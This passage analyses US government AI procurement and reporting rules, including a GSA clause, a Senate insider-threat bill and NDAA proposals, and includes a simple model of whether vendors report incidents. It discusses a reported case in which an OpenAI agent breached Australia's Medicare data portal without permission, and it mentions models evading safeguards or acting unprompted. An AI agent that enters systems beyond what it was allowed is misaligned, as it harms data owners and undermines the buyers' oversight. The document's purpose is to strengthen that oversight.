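The Defense Department does not appear to have adopted an equivalent clause. It has its own rules for buying technology, and its contracting officers have used a revised version since February 2026 under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*. The GSA clause does not govern the agreements that the department negotiates directly with AI companies. Some of those agreements may contain similar terms, but much of their content is secret.

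A military office could still encounter the clause if it ordered through GSA. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that GSA intended the June draft for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, which defense offices can also use.

Congress has come closest to requiring a defense counterpart. According to LawAI, a legal research organization, the defense authorization act for 2026 provides for a framework to assess AI models and for security requirements in AI procurement. The framework could give program offices a common way to judge models, but it would not by itself require a vendor to disclose when a model had become worse.

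### The Senate reporting bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed such an obligation in the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

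| What the company would have to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report national security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 72 hours after discovery |
| Report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior | 7 days after discovering that the issue is material |
| Certify that the information it has given is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

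Companies would also have to describe their security practices, who can access the weights, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. Much of this information would be for show, but a defense office that knew who could tamper with a model during training would have a better basis for trusting one vendor over another than the Pentagon had in its dispute with Anthropic.

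The regular certificate would make a vendor's silence more informative, because a vendor that hid a reportable incident would have to sign a false statement within 90 days. As in the MORSECORP case, the government would not have to show that anyone was harmed.

The bill is mainly about security, and its reports are meant to protect the department from risks that arise from contractors' security practices. It might not require a contractor to report that a model often leaves important details out of intelligence summaries, although that failure could matter more to a particular office than an attempted theft. The $100 million threshold would also exempt small resellers, and which other deals it covered could depend on whether the department counted a deal's ceiling or the money spent. The agreements of July 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each, but actual spending could be lower.

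### The 2027 defense authorization act

In October 2026 the bill was still a proposal. In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks linked the reporting duty to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress uses to set military policy. Lawmakers had already proposed several related provisions that year, which differed most in whether they would require contractors to do anything.

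In June, *S. 4656* (Gillibrand, 2026) proposed broader rules for the military's use of AI. It would have required contractors to report some AI incidents within 72 hours and others within seven days, and the defense secretary would then have had a week to tell Congress, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The bill had no cosponsors. A House subcommittee's draft of the authorization act included a Defense Department program to report, track and fix AI incidents, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

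Representative Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a much weaker measure for the House version. The department would issue guidance on protecting AI systems from spies and disloyal employees, which contractors would be expressly free to ignore. Such guidance might help a company that wanted to improve its security, but the department would not learn from it which companies had done so.

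The armed services committees were still receiving lobbying letters about the act in October, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It was not yet clear which of these provisions, if any, would become law.

### The Medicare breach as a test

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

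Under the GSA clause, even a US agency that used the same agent would probably not have heard the news any sooner. The clause's seven-day notice applies to changes in a model, and an agent can break into a computer without any change to its model. The drafts also required vendors to report security incidents within 72 hours. But the related duty to preserve records covered only incidents "involving Government Data", so OpenAI could have argued that an Australian portal was outside the rule.

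The Senate bill fits the case better because it covers actions that a model takes unprompted. If OpenAI qualified as a covered contractor and had recognized the breach as material by the end of June, the Pentagon would have heard about it by July 7, at least eight weeks before the Australian government did. A defense office running similar agents could have used those weeks to restrict their network access.

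But the seven days would start only when the company discovered that the issue was material. Since the breach did little direct harm, a company might have decided in good faith that it was immaterial. For a buyer, the harm done in one incident is a poor guide to its importance, because an agent that enters a health portal without permission may do the same in a military network, where the damage could be far greater.

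The 90-day certificate would have been a slow backstop. A company that certified just before a breach on June 30 would not have had to certify again until late September, by which time the Australian government already knew. The bill would have sent the report to the Pentagon, so the Australians whose data was at risk would have depended on the Pentagon to pass it on.

### Who would notice a missing report

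A buyer that runs the same test before and after an update can sometimes detect a weakened safeguard that the vendor failed to report. It is much less likely to notice an incident that the vendor's agent causes on someone else's network. The victim may not detect the intrusion, or may detect it without knowing whose agent was responsible. The remaining check is the vendor's employees, who might read the agent's logs and could sue under the False Claims Act over a false certificate.

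The GSA clause requires vendors to report their own material violations within 72 hours. A vendor that hides a violation therefore commits a second one, which is no easier to detect than the first.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a vendor an amount *L* in lost business. If it keeps quiet, the incident comes out anyway with probability *q*, and the vendor then loses *L* and also pays a penalty *P*. A vendor that cares only about money will report if

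*L* < *q*(*L* + *P*), or *P* > *L*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If the lost business is worth $50 million, the penalty has to exceed the following amounts.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $450 million |
| 25% | $150 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 75% | $17 million |

GSA's cap on removal costs would be $50 million on a $200 million order. Even if an agency could collect the full amount for a missing report, it would be enough to deter hiding incidents only if at least half of hidden incidents became known. Under the Senate bill, the department would probably rely on ordinary contract remedies, such as a poor performance rating or termination, and on the False Claims Act when a certificate was false.

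The department could also lower *L* by treating a prompt report as a reason to fix the problem together and reserving termination for concealment. A much smaller penalty would then be enough to get vendors to report. Very few would report an incident if doing so meant losing the whole contract, and after Anthropic's exclusion, vendors may need a written promise that it won't.

The rules could settle what counts as material by listing events that a vendor must always report, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission. An engineer who saw such an event in the logs would then know that the company had to report it, and would have a much stronger case against the company if it certified that it had nothing to report.
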